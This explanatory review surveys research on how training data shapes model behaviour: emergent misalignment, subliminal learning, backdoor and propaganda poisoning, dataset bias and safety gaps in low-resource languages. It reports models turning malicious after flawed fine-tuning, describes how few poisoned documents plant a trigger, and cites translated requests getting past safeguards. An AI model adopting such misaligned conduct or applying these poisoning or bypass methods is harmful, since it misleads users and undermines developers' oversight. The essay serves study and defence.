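In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

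Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers about the same subjects had no such effect, so the errors were responsible. Subtle errors, which human reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

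The effect also occurs in models from developers other than OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked eight unrelated questions 30 times each, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on sound advice gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time.

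According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, from patient teachers to fictional villains. Fine-tuning then favours any change in the weights that makes the bad answers more probable. One such change makes the model imitate a character who would give bad answers. That character would also answer badly about crime, power and other people, so the change affects those subjects too.

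Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, to find which features had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards this feature made its answers malicious, and steering the misaligned models away from it improved their behaviour. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering a single feature of this sort produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning had produced. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong advice also caused emergent misalignment without giving the model bad examples to copy, which suggests that the character was already present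 in the model before this training.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a share too low for the ordinary tests to detect any misalignment. The damage was easy to repair, at least in this case, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers. A similar number of examples of correct health advice worked nearly as well.

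The framing of bad examples may matter as much as their content. Tice and colleagues cite work on "inoculation prompting", in which the training data includes an explicit context for the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to produce it. This makes the model less likely to behave that way elsewhere, perhaps because the context explains the bad answers without the model having to adopt a bad character. By contrast, their own documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

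Critics have called the standard test for emergent misalignment unrealistic and too sensitive to its scoring thresholds. It uses a handful of open-ended questions, and another language model scores the answers. Vetter and colleagues defend the scoring by citing a study in which a similar model judge agreed with two human readers more than 90% of the time. This agreement supports the individual scores but does not show how often a misaligned model would do harm in normal use.

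### Whether human errors have the same effect

Language models wrote the bad examples in most of these experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human mistakes, including insecure functions from real software and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the models gave answers that looked malicious, but they also rambled. After the researchers excluded overly incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset. Training on faulty human work led to only slightly more misalignment than training on sound human work, and it barely activated the toxic persona feature.

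Vetter and colleagues tried to find human writing that would cause the effect by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many of the documents they found were about villains, domination and abuse. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then prepared two kinds of training example from these documents. For the first, it tidied the human text while keeping its content and tone. For the second, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

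The tidied human text led to misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time and often made the models incoherent. The new questions and answers led to misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with far less incoherence. Subject matter also had an effect, because examples based on randomly chosen documents caused less misalignment. It is unclear whether the rest of the difference came from the structure of the answers or from the machine's phrasing.

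Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since even the most upvoted answers caused misalignment, errors cannot be the whole cause, and the fine-tuning may have weakened the models' earlier safety training. One of the study's two scores can also fall when an answer makes no sense, so it may partly reflect the incoherence that Wang and colleagues excluded.

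When GPT-4o lightly reworded the answers in four of Wang and colleagues' human datasets, however, models trained on the reworded answers were less incoherent and less misaligned than models trained on the originals. This result and the earlier one, in which machine phrasing made matters worse, would both make sense if models learn more readily from text that resembles their own output, whether it teaches good or bad conduct. Nobody has tested this directly by having people and models write the same lessons in the same format.

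### Traits hidden in numbers

Machine-written data can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and studied when the effect occurs.

The researchers first instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and the punctuation between them. They then fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it about its favourite animal. In one version, 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 9% before training.

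The instruction to love wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights until it makes similar choices, and some of the adjustments that reproduce the numbers also reproduce the preference. This explanation implies that the two models need similar starting weights, because a network with differently arranged weights would have to match the numbers through different adjustments. An earlier study found that the preference no longer transferred if training skipped the places where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers.

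Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can pick up violent tendencies from each other through data that contains no references to violence.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile, however. It occurred with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best size for the addition differed between cats and eagles, and no size worked for dolphins. The effect also required a similar system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) in the student's training and test. When the researchers removed that prompt from the test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50% to 13%. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, but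 OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

Even a fragile effect of this kind is a reason to track provenance. Two lists of numbers can look equally harmless and still train a model differently, depending on which model generated them and under what instructions. A developer could not tell which list to avoid by inspecting the content, but might be able to from a record of its origin. The risk is most relevant to a company that uses one model to generate training data for another version of the same model. Using human data would avoid the risk, and generating the data with a different kind of model might too. Licensing the data would not help, because a licence does not change the data.

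### Junk posts written by people

Data from people can also harm a model's conduct. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how trivial social media posts affect models. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental effects of too much online content. They drew on a million posts from Twitter, now X, dated between 2021 and 2023, and defined junk posts in two ways.

The first definition used only a post's length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while posts in the comparison group had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high quality, treating conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Its ratings matched human readers' ratings 76% of the time.

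The researchers further pretrained four existing models on one of these groups of posts, then briefly fine-tuned them on instructions. For the first definition, each group contained about 1.2 million tokens. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Higher scores are better on the first two tests, and lower scores are better on the third.

| Test | No posts | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | "High-quality" posts | "Junk" posts |
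|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

The evidence is strongest for reasoning. Training on junk posts lowered reasoning scores under both definitions of junk, and the most common fault was answering without working through the problem first. Training on very short texts could easily teach that habit, but length was not the only cause. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points in reasoning between junk and comparison posts, while selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0.

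The safety results are harder to interpret because the comparison posts also made the model less safe. Under the second definition, "high-quality" posts reduced safety almost as much as junk did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on any Twitter posts, which fits other evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Under the first definition, junk was clearly worse, but mainly because it was short. Selecting by length alone produced a safety gap of 28.6 points, while selecting by popularity alone produced a gap of 6.4 points.

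Xing and colleagues describe the decline as persistent. After they trained the model on 50,000 instruction examples to reverse it, the model was still 17.3 points short of its original level on reasoning, 9 points short on long texts and 17.4 points worse on safety. More pretraining on clean web text helped less. These repairs were small by commercial standards. Tice and colleagues post-trained models of a similar size on 2.15 million conversations, so the damage may not be permanent.

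The experiment also used an unusually high proportion of Twitter posts, which real pretraining mixes with a great deal of other text. When short, popular posts made up only 20% of the material, the model scored 71.2 on reasoning and 68.6 on safety risk, about the same as the 72.1 and 68.0 it scored with none.

People probably wrote nearly all of these posts, given their dates, so human authorship alone does not make data safe. Popularity with human readers does not make it safe either, and was associated with worse reasoning. The experiment included no machine-written posts, so it cannot show whether such posts would have been better or worse. The most successful attempts to improve conduct, by Tice and colleagues and by Anthropic, used machine-written text, although people decided what it should teach.

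Defenders of creators could reply that they want developers to pay for books and journalism, not viral tweets. Xing and colleagues did not test that argument, because their comparison group consisted of long posts that nobody had liked or shared. A fair test would include professionally edited work.

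## Studies of deliberate contamination

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what went into the corpus, but when developers train on the open web, strangers choose part of it. Crawlers copy billions of pages, and anyone can publish a page, edit a wiki or comment on an article. No developer can read it all, so text written to influence a model may get through. Researchers call planting such text "poisoning". A government that fills the web with its own account of events can have a similar effect, even if it never considered AI.

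### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. On that assumption, larger models should be safer, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The behaviour they chose was harmless and consisted of writing gibberish.

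With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and the standard training runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or one token in 620,000 |

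The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the backdoor worked just as well. This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can also learn from fewer examples. The result is consistent with the image experiment, in which the proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. That experiment fixed the length of training, so a higher proportion meant that the model saw unsafe pictures more often.

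The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the Llama models refused as usual and did about as well on standard tests as models without the backdoor, so those tests alone would not have revealed it.

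Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and a more complex one might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test, for instance, whether poisoned documents could make an agent take malicious actions in certain situations. Their largest corpus was also less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models is an extrapolation.

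They also did not put the poisoned base models through realistic post-training. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures a milder kind of poisoning, in which planted comments favour one of two rival names. Comments making up 0.1% of the tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured name by 18.6 percentage points. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in that model, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect.

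That is encouraging, but it may not apply to backdoors. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions can weaken a general preference, but it may not affect a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a planted action must survive the entire training of an agent.

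### Medical misinformation

False medical text in training data can do harm without a trigger, because anyone who asks about the subject may get a wrong answer. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public corpus that includes a large collection of medical research. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, despite the sound medical writing in the same corpus.

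According to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This modest increase does not amount to the wholly compromised model described in Tangermann's headline, but even a small rise in bad advice could hurt many people if a popular system gave it.

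More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) adds that neither adjusting the model later nor retrieving outside documents solved the problem.

Alber and colleagues had more success with a check on the model's answers. A knowledge graph is a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. Their program compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags those it cannot match. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught, R, with the share of flags that were correct, P:

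F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check works whatever caused the error, including an innocent mistake in the corpus. But it needs a complete, up-to-date graph, and few subjects outside medicine have so much settled knowledge in graph form.

### State media in training corpora

Propaganda reaches training corpora in much larger amounts. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus, for five-word sequences that also occur in news coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents (3.1 million), about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched.

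*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the website Good Authority, describes an experiment in which researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on state media text. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained model called China a democracy. The researchers advise caution about this result because the text a model sees last tends to influence it most.

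Commercial developers keep their corpora secret, so the evidence about their models is indirect. When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web phrases. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. Human raters judged the Chinese-language answer to a political question more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free. That correlation could have other causes, such as developers post-training their models more thoroughly in some languages than in others. The researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence AI.

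Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used web addresses to find state media pages in web corpora. They counted public broadcasters and private outlets under state control as state media, along with state-owned outlets. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 rating to every year; with 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

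Controlled outlets still account for a small share of English web pages. All state media together fell from 0.36% of pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets had grown sharply in 2016, but Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. Opting out may protect those publishers, but it meant that almost all the state media left in the corpus came from controlled outlets. The count does not cover private newspapers outside state control or articles that developers license directly.

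In languages with little web text, state media can be a major source. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets.

### Training data or live search

Propaganda in a chatbot's answers is harder to trace to training data, because many chatbots also search the web. The dispute centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The test covered ten chatbots and 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes the result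 to "LLM grooming", the mass publication of articles so that they end up in training data.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects for which searches find few good sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only in order to flag it as disinformation.

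Their own test was small and could not separate the two explanations either. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations in answers to all kinds of questions. But a citation shows what the search tool found, and a model that had learned a false story in training could repeat it without citing anything. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with search turned off. FDD (2026), a US research institute, also limited its study of state-aligned media to citations, because there is no agreed way to measure bias.

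Both explanations can be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Lawfare likewise treats some cases as accidental and others as deliberate. Search results alone can change a model's answers. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave a model a country's state media while asking it about disputed territory, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

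The remedy depends on the cause, because cleaning the training corpus would do nothing about a bad page that a chatbot finds today. The data-void researchers recommend more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects. This is one of the more direct ways that paying for new human work could make AI more reliable, though it would help only if the chatbots could read the results.

### What provenance records could catch

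In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley argues that Britain should treat data provenance as national infrastructure, and notes that the country has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset. Sackley also writes that nobody can filter poisoned data out later. That claim is stronger than the experiments support, because training on clean data weakened at least one backdoor.

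With a digital fingerprint of each file, a developer could tell whether someone had altered a document after it was collected, but not whether the document was already malicious when the crawler first found it, as the 250 in the backdoor scenario would be. If the developer later discovered the backdoor, a record of web addresses and dates could help it trace the source and remove everything else from it. Before then, 250 pages by unknown authors would look much like the billions of other pages. A developer could refuse all pages by unknown authors, but it would lose much of the web.

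A trusted web address is not enough either, because well-known sites publish text by strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives the example of planted comments, which a record naming only the site would miss. Developers therefore also need ways to find backdoors in finished models. *Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless triggers in the training data for its own family of English and French models and released the models so that other researchers could practise finding backdoors.

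Provenance records would probably help more against medical misinformation. A developer who knew which pages came from reviewed journals could rely on those for medical subjects and exclude anonymous ones. This would not catch a mistake in a reputable source, but checking the claims themselves against the knowledge graph might.

State media is hard to measure even though lists of the outlets exist. Li, Haider and colleagues identified it by web address and found that it made up only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, while Waight and colleagues used text matching and flagged 1.64% in a different corpus. The two studies also defined state media differently, but part of the gap may come from other sites reprinting state news, as the Pravda network does. Censorship is even harder to trace. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text by topic because Russian law suppresses alternatives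 to the official view. Even a page with no link to the state may therefore reflect that view, and a complete record of who wrote it would not show what the author was afraid to write.

A licence would not help here either. State news agencies employ professional writers and editors, and a developer could license their archives quite legally.

Chatbots that search can show readers their sources. Without a record of the source, language models "separate the message from the messenger", as Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, told Princeton SPIA (2026). But a link helps only readers who recognise the site. In the data-void study, 30 answers cited Pravda pages without endorsing their claims, and about a third of those presented the pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

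## Studies of how diverse the data is

A corpus can be free of malicious text and still contain too few examples of some group or situation that the model will have to handle. For instance, a speech recogniser trained on very few Scottish speakers will often transcribe their speech incorrectly, and more recordings of such speakers would help.

A model may also learn a false cue, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the world. Suppose a clinic photographs worrying moles beside a ruler and harmless moles without one. A model trained on those photographs could score well by looking for the ruler, then miss cancers photographed without a ruler. More photographs from the same clinic would only strengthen the model's reliance on the ruler. The training data needs photographs that break the pattern, such as harmless moles beside rulers.

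Average accuracy can hide both faults. Suppose a system makes decisions about 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a minority. It gets 2% of the majority wrong (190 people) and 30% of the minority (150 people), so its overall accuracy is 96.6%. An update then lowers the majority's error rate to 1% but raises the minority's to 40%. Total errors fall from 340 to 295 and overall accuracy rises to just over 97%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the update.

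### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In two collections of faces used to test such software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could do well on them while misclassifying many darker-skinned women. The study did not examine the companies' training data, so it did not establish why the error rates differed.

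Most later tests have been of face recognition, a different task in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises tests by NIST. In one test of good-quality photographs, the error rate fell to a third of its 2020 level by 2025. But among the ten best systems in March 2025, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

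Those ratios matter little when someone unlocks a phone, because false matches are rare for everyone, but they matter more when police search a large database with a blurred image. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people, although careless police work also contributed. The ratios are uncertain because cameras, lighting and labelling errors vary between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company put the gap between racial groups at only about 1.5 times in practice.

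In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that police used to search their national database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates applied at a lower setting of the software, and the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. Settings can greatly affect the differences between groups. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that an earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's live system found no significant differences when the software was set to report a match only if two faces were very similar.

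Training data probably explains part of the gap in face recognition accuracy between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches occur even with good photographs, and NIST says one possible cause is that the training data had too few images of a group. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which systems developed in Western countries did better on white faces, while those developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces.

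However, including the same number of faces from each group does not guarantee that the groups are treated equally. One dataset had equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Indian and Asian faces consistently took up more of the picture. Making a system fairer does not have to make it less accurate. NIST found in 2019 that the systems with the smallest gaps between groups in database searches were also among the most accurate.

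### Skin disease

The evidence on skin disease is weaker. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reviews a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in medium and dark skin than in the lightest skin. ChatGPT is a general-purpose model, so the result may not apply to specialised programs. But *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* reports that leading specialised programs also do worse on darker skin, and that the large datasets used to train them lack skin tone labels. Without labels, developers cannot easily count how many examples of each skin tone a dataset contains.

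A small 2021 experiment in the same review suggests that the number of images is not the whole explanation. A researcher trained one set of models on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin. The models trained on lighter skin were better at distinguishing melanoma from another skin cancer. The cause could be the appearance of the disease, the quality of the photographs or chance.

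As recently as October 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* said that studies of magnified skin images rarely report accuracy separately by skin type. It also said that researchers cannot easily separate the effects of pigmentation from those of the mix of diseases, the part of the body or how the picture was taken. Doctors face a related problem. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* that skin tone can change how a disease looks.

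### Varied images and robustness

A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for example when it has to recognise a dog in a drawing after learning mostly from photographs. OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text from the web, was much more robust than earlier image classifiers. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons: the number of images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's training objective.

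They had to separate robustness from general ability, because a better classifier usually does better on every test. They defined effective robustness as

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

where a₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and a₂ is its accuracy on a less familiar test. β(a₁) is the score that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same a₁ would get on the less familiar test. If an ordinary model falls from 75% to 63% and another falls from 75% to 69%, the second has an effective robustness of 6 points.

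Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the captions and another on plain category labels for the same pictures. The model trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the cause of robustness by showing that removing pictures at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The main cause was the variety of the training images.

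*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of this benefit came from training on the same kinds of picture that appeared in the tests. The researchers trained CLIP models on 57 million images. When all the images were photographs, accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar pictures was 17.8%. Replacing 16 million of the photographs with such pictures raised that accuracy to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one percentage point.

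Varied training data can also help a model with a style it has never seen. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of similar size and tested them on naming the objects in sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost all photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
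| The same, plus sketches of objects that were only ever wrong answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The third row shows a false cue. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to label every sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. Adding sketches therefore helped or hurt depending on what they showed. Variety also had limits, since no mixture of other styles taught the models to recognise very crude doodles.

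### More data and better balance

A larger web crawl can bring in more rare material without changing the overall balance of the data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computation. The larger dataset made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly feature Western subjects. But one model's accuracy at guessing which country a household photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Performance also improved more in languages that are rare on the web than in common ones.

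More data did not reduce gender bias. When the researchers had the models label random pictures "male" or "female", the models chose "male" about 85% of the time with either dataset. A tenfold larger sample from the same source has the same imbalance. The researchers also report smaller differences in accuracy between income groups and between regions with the larger dataset, but for their largest model the income gap fell only from 33.0 to 32.1.

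Changing the balance of languages in the data helped where size alone was not enough. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues raised each language's share to 1% by using its examples more often. Results in those languages improved considerably, while results in the common languages worsened only slightly.

### Whose material quality filters remove

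Filtering can undo these gains. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs in which the text matched the picture well. The resulting model did better on the Western tests than one trained on a random English sample of the same size, but worse on tests of cultural diversity.

Text filters have similar effects. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined a copy of the filter used for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and news. Among high school newspapers, it favoured those from schools in richer, better-educated and urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). *Language Models* (2023) adds that such a filter's quality ratings don't match whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer Prize.

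In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove text in this variety than mainstream text. The variety made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in one filtered strictly for educational content. These shares are probably too high, because when speakers of the variety checked a sample that software had flagged, they found its features in fewer than half of the documents.

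Keeping all the text would also cause problems. The speakers thought that non-native speakers or machines had probably written about half of the genuine-looking examples in one filtered corpus, and some came from companies' social media accounts. They also judged that about a quarter of the examples reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. A model trained on more of this text might learn a caricature. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be more representative, but few are available online.

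### Safety in languages with little training data

The language coverage of training data affects safety. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they bypassed a leading model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Newer results suggest a smaller but persistent gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other five languages were. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Software translated the requests and judged the answers, so some of these results may be errors. Finding no unsafe answers among 75 in English is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

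*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Some models refused harmless requests while others missed dangerous ones, and the safety judgements agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. That figure may sound worse than it is if it requires all 12 languages to agree. In that case, a model that gave its usual result 84% of the time in each language, independently, would agree across all 12 about as often.

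A model might fail in a low-resource language because it barely understands the language or because its safety training does not carry over. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation, since models also follow ordinary instructions less reliably in these languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports the second with measurements of models' internal activity in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases, harmful requests produced less than 10% of the activity that accompanies refusal in English, even though the models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests.

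If the second explanation is right, more books or news in Hausa might not be enough without safety training in Hausa. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) applied a safety method called Soteria to existing models, and unsafe answers fell in both common and rare languages. In Tamil, one model's unsafe rate was as low as 1%. Developers also build separate filters for harmful text, one of which covers 119 languages, but much of the data used to train these filters is machine-translated English. Translation can't supply examples of threats or slurs that exist only in the local culture.

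### Why models give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on questions with many good answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical answers. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers call this similarity a long-term safety risk because it could make human thought more uniform.

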